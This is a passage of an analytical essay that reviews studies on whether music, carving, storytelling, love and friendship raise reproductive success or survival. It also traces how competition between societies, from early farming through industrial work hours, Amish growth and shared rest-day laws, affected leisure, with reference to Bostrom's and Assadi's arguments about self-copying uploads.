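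If music evolved to attract mates, musical people should have more partners, start having sex earlier or have more children. Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All* reports that men with higher musical achievement had more children. Every other link either was too weak to distinguish from chance or went in the opposite direction from the one predicted. For instance, people with a better ear for music first had sex at a later age.

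The correlation between men's musical achievement and their number of children was 0.09, so achievement accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences. A link this weak can still matter to selection. Breeders predict how much a trait will change in one generation with the formula

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. The heritability *h*² is the share of the differences in the trait that comes from genes, and *R* is the change in the trait's average in the next generation. If the standard deviation of the number of children is 0.6 times the average, a correlation of 0.09 makes *S* about 0.054 standard deviations. Mosing and colleagues estimated *h*² at 0.57 for men's achievement, which gives a change of 0.03 standard deviations. Sons also inherit from their mothers, and women showed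 no such correlation, so the change is about 0.015 per generation. Over 50 generations, it would total three quarters of a standard deviation.

Selection can favor musical men only if the genes that help men succeed in music also lead to more children. Studies of twins can test this. If the same genes do both, a man's musical achievement should predict how many children his twin brother has, and predict it better for identical twins, who share all their genes, than for fraternal twins. Mosing and colleagues estimated the genetic correlation between musical achievement and number of children at 0.41, but if the true correlation were zero, chance would still produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in five. Their data therefore fit both steady selection for musical men and no selection.

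They also suggested that musical achievement might signal to women that a man would be a good father, since practice takes discipline and conscientiousness. If so, women would be choosing men for their discipline, which men could also show in other ways.

### Woodcarvers in Papua

A population with high birth rates allows a more direct test than Sweden, where people can choose how many children to have. For *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success* (2025), Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues interviewed 231 Asmat and Kamoro men in Papua, Indonesia. Any man there can learn to carve, which takes years of apprenticeship and brings prestige. The 101 carvers had 4.45 children on average, and the 130 other men had 3.64.

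The carvers were also about two years older on average, and they scored higher on conscientiousness and creativity. To measure creativity, the researchers gave each man 30 seconds to think of uses for a stone. The table shows how the carvers' lead changes after different adjustments.

| Adjusted for | Extra children per carver | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.62 | Yes |
| Age, allowing for little increase in children after 40 | 0.52 | No, but close |
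| Age, conscientiousness, creativity and coordination | −0.16 | No |

The result in the last row has two possible explanations. Conscientious, inventive men may be more likely both to become carvers and to have large families, in which case carving itself doesn't increase family size. Or years of carving may make men more conscientious and inventive, in which case adjusting for those qualities hides a real benefit of carving. We can't tell which is right from interviews at a single point in time. Either way, a man with the same qualities who didn't carve would apparently have had about as many children.

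The study also gives little sign that carving lowers a man's fitness, despite the years it takes to learn. But this evidence is weak, because the fully adjusted result is compatible with carvers having anywhere from about 0.7 fewer children to 0.4 more. Sorokowski and colleagues also counted births rather than surviving children, and didn't measure how good each man's carvings were.

Owning art may bring more admiration than making it. In the earlier study of collectors, Sorokowski and colleagues asked 180 people from the same region to compare two men of the same age with many carvings, one who had made his own and one who had collected them. Of the 76 women, 55 preferred the collector as a husband, and 65 thought he had the higher status. Nearly all of the 104 men thought the collector would be more successful with women, but only 54 thought he would have more children, about what chance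 would produce.

The women gave opinions about imaginary men, and no one compared the collector with an equally rich man who owned no carvings. The women may simply have preferred wealth, in which case financial records could also show that a man is rich.

### Storytellers in different societies

Earlier research had linked storytelling skill to popularity and larger families among egalitarian hunter-gatherers. *Relationship Between Self‐Reported Storytelling Ability and Reproductive Success Among Three Non‐Western Populations* (2026) looked for the same link in more hierarchical societies in Nigeria, Pakistan and Papua. It compared people's ratings of their own storytelling ability with the number of children they had.

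In Pakistan and Papua, storytelling ability made no clear difference. In Nigeria, good storytellers were less likely to be childless, but those who had children tended to have fewer. Only the childlessness result held up after further adjustments. A talent might therefore help someone find a partner without leading to a large family.

Self-ratings are a poor measure of talent, and the methods differed from those used with hunter-gatherers, so we can't yet attribute the difference to hierarchy. Still, the benefit of storytelling plausibly depends on who has power. A good speaker can win support from the whole camp when everyone decides together, but if a few people control land and marriages, being related to them may matter more. Bostrom's argument depends on this kind of change in conditions, which here occurs within one species.

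### Love among the Hadza

In *Love Influences Reproductive Success in Humans*, Sorokowski, Sorokowska and colleagues (2017) asked 159 married Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, about their feelings for their spouses. The questions covered passion, intimacy (closeness and warmth) and commitment, such as whether they saw the relationship as permanent. The Hadza usually choose their own partners, and divorce is common.

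People who felt more commitment had more children, with a correlation of 0.26. After adjustment for age, sex and body mass, people whose commitment was one standard deviation higher apparently had about 26 percent more children. Women who felt more passion had more children, and those who felt more intimacy had fewer. Among men, neither was clearly linked to the number of children. Commitment, passion and intimacy were not linked to how many children had died.

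The title is stronger than the data can support, because the researchers counted only children from the current marriage. A couple together for 15 years have had more time to have children than a couple together for two, and they may also feel more committed, so the length of the marriage could explain the whole correlation. Sorokowski and colleagues acknowledge that marriage length would have been a better control than age, but thought it too hard to establish reliably. Someone who loved less and remarried often might also have had just as many children across all their marriages.

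Children may also strengthen the bond. *Love as a Commitment Device*, which draws on data from 90 countries, notes that couples with more children are less likely to divorce, even though having children often makes marriages less happy. Sorokowski and colleagues argued that if commitment were merely a result of having children, less committed parents should have lost more children. That does not clearly follow, since a father could become attached to his wife because they have five children, whether or not his attachment helped any of them survive.

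The finch experiment avoided these problems by assigning partners at random. No comparable experiment exists for people, but some societies arrange marriages. In a separate 2017 paper, Sorokowski and other colleagues compared arranged with freely chosen marriages and found that free mate choice did not influence reproductive success. This suggests that the finches' 37 percent advantage can't simply be carried over to people. It doesn't show that love is useless, because couples in arranged marriages may come to love each other.

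### Friends and survival

The evidence that close ties help people survive is much stronger. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies covering 308,849 participants, 29 percent of whom died over an average of 7.5 years. Those with stronger relationships had 50 percent higher odds of surviving, with a margin of error from 42 to 59 percent.

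The 50 percent increase is in the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, not in the number of survivors. If half of the participants had strong ties and half had weak ones, about 75 percent of those with strong ties and 67 percent of those with weak ties would have survived. That is still a large difference, which Holt-Lunstad and colleagues compare to the effects of well-known risks such as smoking.

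The result depended on what researchers measured. In the table, a value of 1 means no difference.

| Measure of social ties | Odds ratio for survival | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of social involvement combined | 1.91 | 1.63–2.23 |
| Not feeling lonely | 1.45 | 1.08–1.94 |
| Being married | 1.33 | 1.20–1.48 |
| Receiving help from others | 1.22 | 0.91–1.63 |
| Not living alone | 1.19 | 0.99–1.44 |

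Sick people may lose touch with their friends, which would make friendship look more protective than it is. But the link between friendship and survival was about as strong among people who were healthy at the start as among patients, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Most of the studies didn't distinguish good relationships from bad ones. Since bad relationships are linked to higher mortality, good friends may help more than the average effect across all relationships.

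Later work has supported the main finding. *Loneliness as health risk* describes a meta-analysis in which social isolation raised the likelihood of death by 29 percent, loneliness by 26 percent and living alone by 32 percent. A newer meta-analysis confirmed the results for isolation and loneliness. *Social Support and Longevity* found 23 meta-analyses on social ties and health, covering 1,187 separate studies.

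Most of this evidence concerns deaths that have little effect on natural selection. The participants in the 2010 analysis were 64 years old on average when researchers first assessed them, and few people have children after that age. Older people may help raise grandchildren, but the studies didn't measure this. The later meta-analysis found that a lack of social ties predicted death more strongly in groups with an average age under 65, so friends may help people survive at younger ages too.

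Strong ties add more to fitness when the years between 20 and 45 are more dangerous. Suppose an odds ratio of 1.5 also applies at those ages. In a safe society where 2 percent of people with weak ties die during those years, strong ties lower the figure to 1.3 percent. If the number of children depended only on surviving, friendship would increase fitness as long as it took less than about 0.7 percent of a person's resources. In a dangerous society where 25 percent die, strong ties lower the figure to 18 percent, and friendship could take up to about 8 percent of resources and still increase fitness. Safety would remove much of this benefit, though friends may also help people find work, find partners and raise children.

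### Song and love in every society

Anthropologists have studied how widespread song and romantic love are, rather than how they affect individuals. In 2019 Samuel Mehr and colleagues reported that music appeared in every society they examined, often in connection with infant care, healing, dance and love. In 1992 William Jankowiak and Edward Fischer searched descriptions of 166 societies for signs of romantic love, such as elopements, love songs and people pining for someone, and found them in 147.

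It is easy to read too much into the evidence on love. A single elopement shows that someone in a society fell in love, but it doesn't show that most people do or that love decides whom they marry. In the other 19 societies, the visiting anthropologist may never have asked about love. Even asking directly may not be enough, since Sorokowski and colleagues were unsure whether the Hadza shared the idea of love their questionnaire was based on.

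The universality of singing also has more than one possible explanation. Singing may have helped parents to calm babies or groups to cooperate. Or it may be "auditory cheesecake", as Pinker thinks, a by-product that exploits the hearing and emotions everyone has. By-products can be universal too. Everyone has a navel, for example, although it has no function after birth. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to know whether singing more helps people to survive or have children, and the studies of Swedish twins and Papuan carvers don't settle that.

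These activities are universal, which supports Bostrom's point that they are not just a result of modern comfort. People also sing and fall in love in places where food is short and many children die.

### If agents reproduce by copying

Studies of humor and art count lovers or births, but uploads that spread by copying would need neither. The nearest equivalent would be how often somebody decides to copy an upload. Wit would help only if the people who pay for copies enjoy it. If buyers care only about output, the Papuan results suggest they might select directly for conscientiousness and inventiveness and ignore the carving.

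The Hadza study can't show whether commitment would help agents without children to raise, because it measured only births and child deaths. To find out, researchers would have to compare committed and uncommitted partners in a setting that doesn't involve children, such as a business or a long expedition.

Survival is different, because every kind of agent has to survive to spread. People gain little fitness from living past the age at which they can help their descendants, but an upload that doesn't age would gain from staying alive at any age. However, many of the ways friends protect people involve the body. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues mention stress, immune function and healthier habits, none of which would apply to a mind without a body.

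Practical help would still be useful to an upload if its hardware failed or its owner went bankrupt. In the 2010 analysis, however, the link between receiving help and survival was too uncertain to rule out that help had no effect. This result may understate the benefit of help, since people who are already ill tend to receive more of it. An upload could also keep a backup, which would protect it from many accidents even if it had no friends.

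## The historical record: what rivalry between societies did to leisure and art

People who sing or carve can raise as many children as their neighbors and still lose out if another society takes their land. Competition between societies has ended whole ways of life. In the largest case, farming replaced hunting and gathering almost everywhere.

### Farming: more people and less leisure

Farming began independently in several parts of the world from about 12,500 years ago. Assadi uses its rise as his main historical example of a change that competition forced and almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, but they got more food from the same land, so they became more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Foragers then had to move, die or take up farming. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake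 in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because no one decided on it.

Farming may also have reduced leisure. In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers the "original affluent society" and argued that they needed to work only two to four hours a day. Critics pointed out that he had little data and that many wild foods take hours to prepare. Comparing foragers in one country with farmers in another doesn't settle whether farming reduced leisure, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

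Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019), in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, compared ten camps of one people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. They noted what everyone in a camp was doing four times a day, making 10,706 observations of 359 people. Adults spent about 35 percent of daylight at leisure, which included resting, talking, playing and sleeping. They were close to another adult for 72 percent of that time, so less leisure probably means less company too.

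Agta camps ranged from those where all work outside the camp was foraging to those where up to 80 percent of it was something else, mostly labor on other people's rice farms. The trend across camps implies that adults in the camps that foraged least had about 15 percentage points less of their daylight free than adults in the camps that only foraged. The gap was about 22 points for women, but for men it was small enough to be due to chance. University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019) puts the extra work at around ten hours a week.

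The Agta are an imperfect model of prehistory. Their neighbors' rice fields yield far more than the first farms did. The Agta also trade or sell half of their meat and fish, mostly for farmed food, which foragers could not do before farming began.

*Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) makes the picture of leisured foragers look less convincing. It covers 863 adults in eight small-scale societies and counts housework, cooking and childcare as work. Among people who produced nothing for the market, men worked about 45 hours a week and women about 53. Men who worked entirely for the market worked 10 to 15 hours more, while women's hours hardly differed. Market work therefore reduced men's leisure in these societies, whereas farm work reduced women's leisure among the Agta. However, the Efe of central Africa, the closest of the eight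 to full-time foragers, worked the second least.

If farming meant more work, it needed some other advantage to spread. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated how many calories people obtained per hour of labor, including time spent processing food and replacing what they lost in storage or kept for seed. Foraging yielded about 1,660 calories per hour and growing cereals about 1,040, or 63 percent as much. Allowing for bad harvests and the long wait for a crop lowers this to about 58 percent. Most of the likely errors make early farming look more productive than it was compared with foraging, since recent farmers have metal tools and better crops than the first farmers had, and recent foragers live on poorer land than early foragers did.

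A forager could still gain from planting a small garden, because it would replace only her least productive foraging. This no longer holds once farming provides most of the food, because she would then have to give up her most productive foraging. Bowles therefore suggests two other reasons farming spread. Mothers who stay in one place can raise children more easily. Farmers may also have armed themselves to protect their stored food and livestock from looters, and their dense populations could then push out their neighbors.

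Suppose each worker has to provide 4,000 calories a day, enough for two people, and the same land supports twenty farmers for every forager. At Bowles's rates, the work takes a forager 2.4 hours and a farmer 3.8, so the more numerous farmers each have 1.4 fewer hours of leisure a day. A model by Guzman and Weisdorf (2015) produces a similar result, in which farmers are more numerous than their foraging ancestors but are worse fed and work longer hours.

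The Agta show how families can grow while health declines. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, found more infections and child deaths in settled camps, but mothers there still had greater reproductive success. *Demography of grandmothering* gives fertility rates of 7.7 children for settled mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. At those rates, settled mothers have more surviving children unless their children's chance of survival is at least 14 percent lower.

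Researchers dispute how general this is. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed records of 10,250 women in 27 societies. Women who farmed more tended to have more children than others in their own society, but farming societies did not clearly have higher fertility than foraging ones.

The archaeological evidence also conflicts. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites an estimate from cemeteries that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10 after farming began. But *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* found that farming and foraging populations both grew by only 0.04 percent a year in the long run. At that rate, barely more than two children per woman survive to have children of their own, so a mother of ten would typically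 have lost nearly eight. Perhaps populations grew quickly for a short time after adopting farming and then stopped growing, which a long-run average could hide.

In Europe, at least, foraging seems to have declined more because farmers displaced foragers than because foragers chose to farm. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulated the spread of farming and compared the results with ancient DNA from 618 people. In the simulation that fit best, farmers advanced about a kilometer a year and rarely had children with foragers, and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year. The model also assumes the twenty-to-one ratio used in the example above.

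The farmers who displaced foragers still had music, love and play, though probably less time for them. Farming couldn't remove people's desire for these activities. Dyble and colleagues also suggest that Agta men may have kept their leisure because they were already near the minimum rest they needed. If so, even a very demanding way of life must leave some free time, though people might spend all of it asleep.

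### Longer hours in early industry, then shorter ones

Industrialization may have reduced leisure again before increasing it. In *The Longest Years*, Voth (2001) estimated working hours from English court records, in which witnesses often mentioned what they were doing when they saw a crime. His estimate for men in 1760 was about 2,576 hours a year, based on their being awake for 17 hours a day and working 41.5 percent of that time. The figure rose to 3,328 hours in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830, or about 65 hours a week.

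The increase in working time from 1760 to 1830 could be anything from 4 to 55 percent. In London the working day apparently stayed at about 11 hours. Most of the extra work was done on religious holidays and Mondays, which many men had previously taken off. People also consumed more, but after adjusting for their lost leisure, Voth concluded that they were no better off.

Few of Voth's witnesses were women. *Did women have an industrious revolution?* applied a version of his method to women in London and found only a slight increase in paid work, and no sign that they had ever taken Mondays off. It also shows that such estimates depend heavily on which witnesses are included. A shopkeeper who reported a theft from her own shop, for example, was bound to be at work at the time. Leaving out such cases reduced the estimate for women in the 1750s from 3,070 hours to 2,298.

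Even if men's hours did rise, competition may not have been the reason. The historian Jan de Vries argued that households worked more because they wanted to buy new goods. If so, they gave up leisure for things they preferred, not because a rival forced them to.

Working hours in rich countries then fell for over a century. In 2007 the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimated that workers in Germany averaged close to 3,300 hours a year in 1870, and Americans about 3,100. By the early 2020s the averages were about 1,340 and 1,800. Part of the decline reflects more part-time jobs, and the figures leave out unpaid work at home, but full-time workers also gained shorter days, free weekends and paid holidays.

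Some of this free time helped workers produce more per hour. During the First World War, Britain badly needed shells, and many munitions workers had very long weeks. The economist John Pencavel later found that people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. Below about 49 hours, however, output fell roughly in proportion to hours. An employer who cared only about profit would therefore have cut the longest weeks anyway, but fatigue alone doesn't explain why Germans now work far less than 49 hours a week.

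Bostrom can explain the rest by noting that the economy has grown faster than the population. England from 1760 to 1830 fits this view, because its population roughly doubled, living standards improved only slowly, and people apparently worked more. Later, incomes rose well above subsistence and hours fell. Output per hour that grows by 2 percent a year increases thirteenfold in 130 years. People can then halve their hours and still earn six and a half times as much, but only if a growing population doesn't use up the gain.

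An optimist could reply that Germany, Britain, France and the United States fought two world wars and competed for markets during this period, yet their workers gained leisure. Competition between firms and countries helped to produce the inventions that made this possible. On this view, rich competitive societies use some of their wealth for leisure, just as they do for better food.

Both accounts can be true of the past 150 years, because birth rates fell while rivalry continued. They imply different outcomes for a population that can grow as fast as its economy, which no industrial society has yet had for long. Among the societies that Page, Ringen and colleagues studied, women had about 5.5 children where people took little part in the market economy and 3.5 where they took a large part. Markets seem to reduce human birth rates, which helps preserve the wealth that pays for leisure. Uploads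 that copy themselves might not respond to markets this way.

### Why concerts become more expensive and still go on

Rising productivity makes some leisure activities more expensive. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why orchestras and theaters were always short of money. A half-hour quartet takes four musicians two hours of combined labor, as it did in Mozart's time, while factories now produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or too few people will become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

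Suppose factory output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, musicians' output stays the same, and wages rise equally for both. After 100 years, a concert costs about seven times as many factory goods as before, but an hour's wages also buy about seven times as many. A factory worker can therefore pay for a ticket with the same number of hours of work, and people can attend as many concerts as before without devoting a larger share of their labor to music.

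If a society wants concerts to increase as fast as factory output, a growing share of its workers must be musicians. A share that starts at 1 percent reaches about 7 percent after 100 years, 35 percent after 200, and 79 percent after 300. Growth of the whole economy slows toward zero. A society competing with a rival interested only in growth could therefore maintain a fixed number of concerts per person far more easily than a fixed ratio of concerts to everything else.

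Cheaper substitutes are a more direct threat. When films with sound arrived in the late 1920s, cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films, because a recording could do the job for almost nothing. Live music survived where audiences wanted to be in the room with performers, and where donors or governments covered the losses. It lasted because listeners had money and a taste for it, and Bostrom's scenario would remove both.

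### Large families that still sing

The Hutterites and Amish, Anabaptist groups in North America that value large families, provide a partial test of what happens when a population grows much faster than its neighbors. Bostrom's figure of nine births per Hutterite woman comes from research published in 1953, when Hutterites were among the fastest-growing populations on record. They had increased from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, about 4.3 percent a year. Hutterite families have since shrunk by roughly half, so a culture that favors children can change before it becomes dominant.

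The Amish have kept up their growth for longer. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania counted about 178,000 in 2000 and about 400,000 in 2024, an increase of 3.4 percent a year. Couples typically have six or seven children, most of whom join the church as adults, and few outsiders convert. Growth this fast could turn a small group into a majority. If it continued, there would be as many Amish in 200 years as there are Americans today. It may not continue, because farmland is limited and the Amish could follow the Hutterites toward smaller families.

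These communities give up much of what Bostrom feared losing. Most Amish churches forbid television and radio and discourage dancing, musical instruments and posing for photographs. Children usually leave school at about 14, so few become scientists or professional philosophers. Traditional Hutterite colonies have similar rules, although some now allow instruments and choirs.

The Amish keep other activities, mostly ones that need little money. They sing without instruments, and one hymn at their Sunday services can last 20 minutes. Young people meet on Sunday evenings to sing, and many find their spouses this way. Children play softball and volleyball, women make elaborate quilts together, and families spend much of their free time visiting one another. Even as their population has grown rapidly, Amish people have continued to choose their own spouses, tell jokes and look after aging parents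 at home.

The banned amusements may not have been the ones that took the most time or resources. Strict rules can also show who is committed to a group, because people who aren't will leave rather than obey them. The anthropologist Richard Sosis and his colleague Eric Bressler studied 83 communes in nineteenth-century America. They found that religious communes tended to last longer if they demanded more sacrifices from their members, but found no such pattern among secular communes. A fast-growing group might therefore ban dancing to keep its members loyal, even if dancing took hardly any time from work.

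Amish growth also depends on the society around them. The Amish sell to richer neighbors, use modern hospitals, and rely on a country that defends them without requiring them to fight. A world of only similar groups might be harsher. Selection has also had little time to change the Amish. They still have ordinary human tastes, and their churches grow because members have children, which requires parents who care about those children.

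### When rivals agree to rest

People have long protected free time through shared rules. If the law closes every shop on Sunday, for example, no shopkeeper loses customers to a rival by taking the day off.

A Sunday closing law can burden people who rest on a different day. In 1961 Orthodox Jewish merchants in Philadelphia told the United States Supreme Court that they already closed on Saturdays, so the Sunday law cost them a second day's trade. The Court ruled against them. One of its concerns was that an exemption might give them an advantage over competitors who had to close on Sunday.

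Two governments tried to replace the shared seven-day week and failed. Revolutionary France introduced a ten-day week in 1793, with one full day of rest, but gave it up within about a decade. In 1929 the Soviet Union gave workers one day off in five and staggered the days so that factories never had to stop. Workers had more days off than before, but many could no longer spend them with the people they loved, because husbands and wives often had different days off. Machines also broke down because no one had clear responsibility for them. The government soon abandoned the staggered days, and in 1940 it restored Sunday as the common day of rest.

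Agreement between countries is harder. In 1919 the new International Labour Organization adopted a treaty limiting industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. The organization's founders feared that a country with poor working conditions would hold back others that wanted better ones. To allow for different stages of development, the treaty let Japan have a 57-hour week in most industries and India a 60-hour one, and it exempted China.

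France ratified the treaty on condition that Germany and Britain did so too, and Italy's ratification was also conditional. Britain and the United States never ratified it. Each government wanted protection from the others, but the treaty could not force any of them to join.

Working hours fell anyway. France and Germany had already introduced the eight-hour day before the treaty, and British unions won a week of about 48 hours in many industries by bargaining with employers. One reason is that high costs make a country's goods harder to sell abroad, but shorter hours don't necessarily raise costs. If people work a quarter less and earn a quarter less, each unit they produce costs about the same in wages, though expensive machines stand idle for longer. The country ends up poorer than it could have been, but its factories can still sell their goods.

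As with the two lineages, a country that works less keeps falling further behind only if its leisure also slows its growth, for instance because the country invests or invents less. But even a constant gap in output can decide a war, so working less is riskier in military rivalry than in trade.

Limits on working hours have been easier to enforce under a common authority. In 1938 the United States passed a law that phased in a 40-hour week, after which most covered employers had to pay extra. The Supreme Court upheld it three years later, partly because states with poor labor standards could otherwise undercut the rest. The European Union later limited the average work week to 48 hours and required at least four weeks of paid leave a year, though Britain obtained an exception for workers who agreed to longer hours. This supports Assadi's view that governments and strong agreements can restrain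 competition, but in all these cases most of the people affected already wanted free time.

### A few generations of evidence

The spread of farming lasted long enough for selection to act. At a kilometer a year, farming took about 3,000 years, or 120 human generations, to cross 3,000 kilometers of Europe. Industrial societies have existed for only about eight generations. If uploads doubled in number every week, 120 doublings would take just over two years, though resources would run out long before then.

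Technology has also changed too quickly for us to tell from history which customs would eventually win. Assadi points out that selection has little time to spread the institutions best suited to one level of technology before the next level arrives. Customs that put a society at a disadvantage can therefore survive for centuries. If progress slows, competition would have longer to remove them. The five-day week is less than two centuries old, so its survival so far is weak evidence about whether it will last for the next ten thousand years.

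Past employers also had to hire humans. A mill owner in 1830 could demand 65 hours a week, but he couldn't hire a worker who didn't need sleep or friends, and he couldn't make a thousand copies of the worker who complained least.
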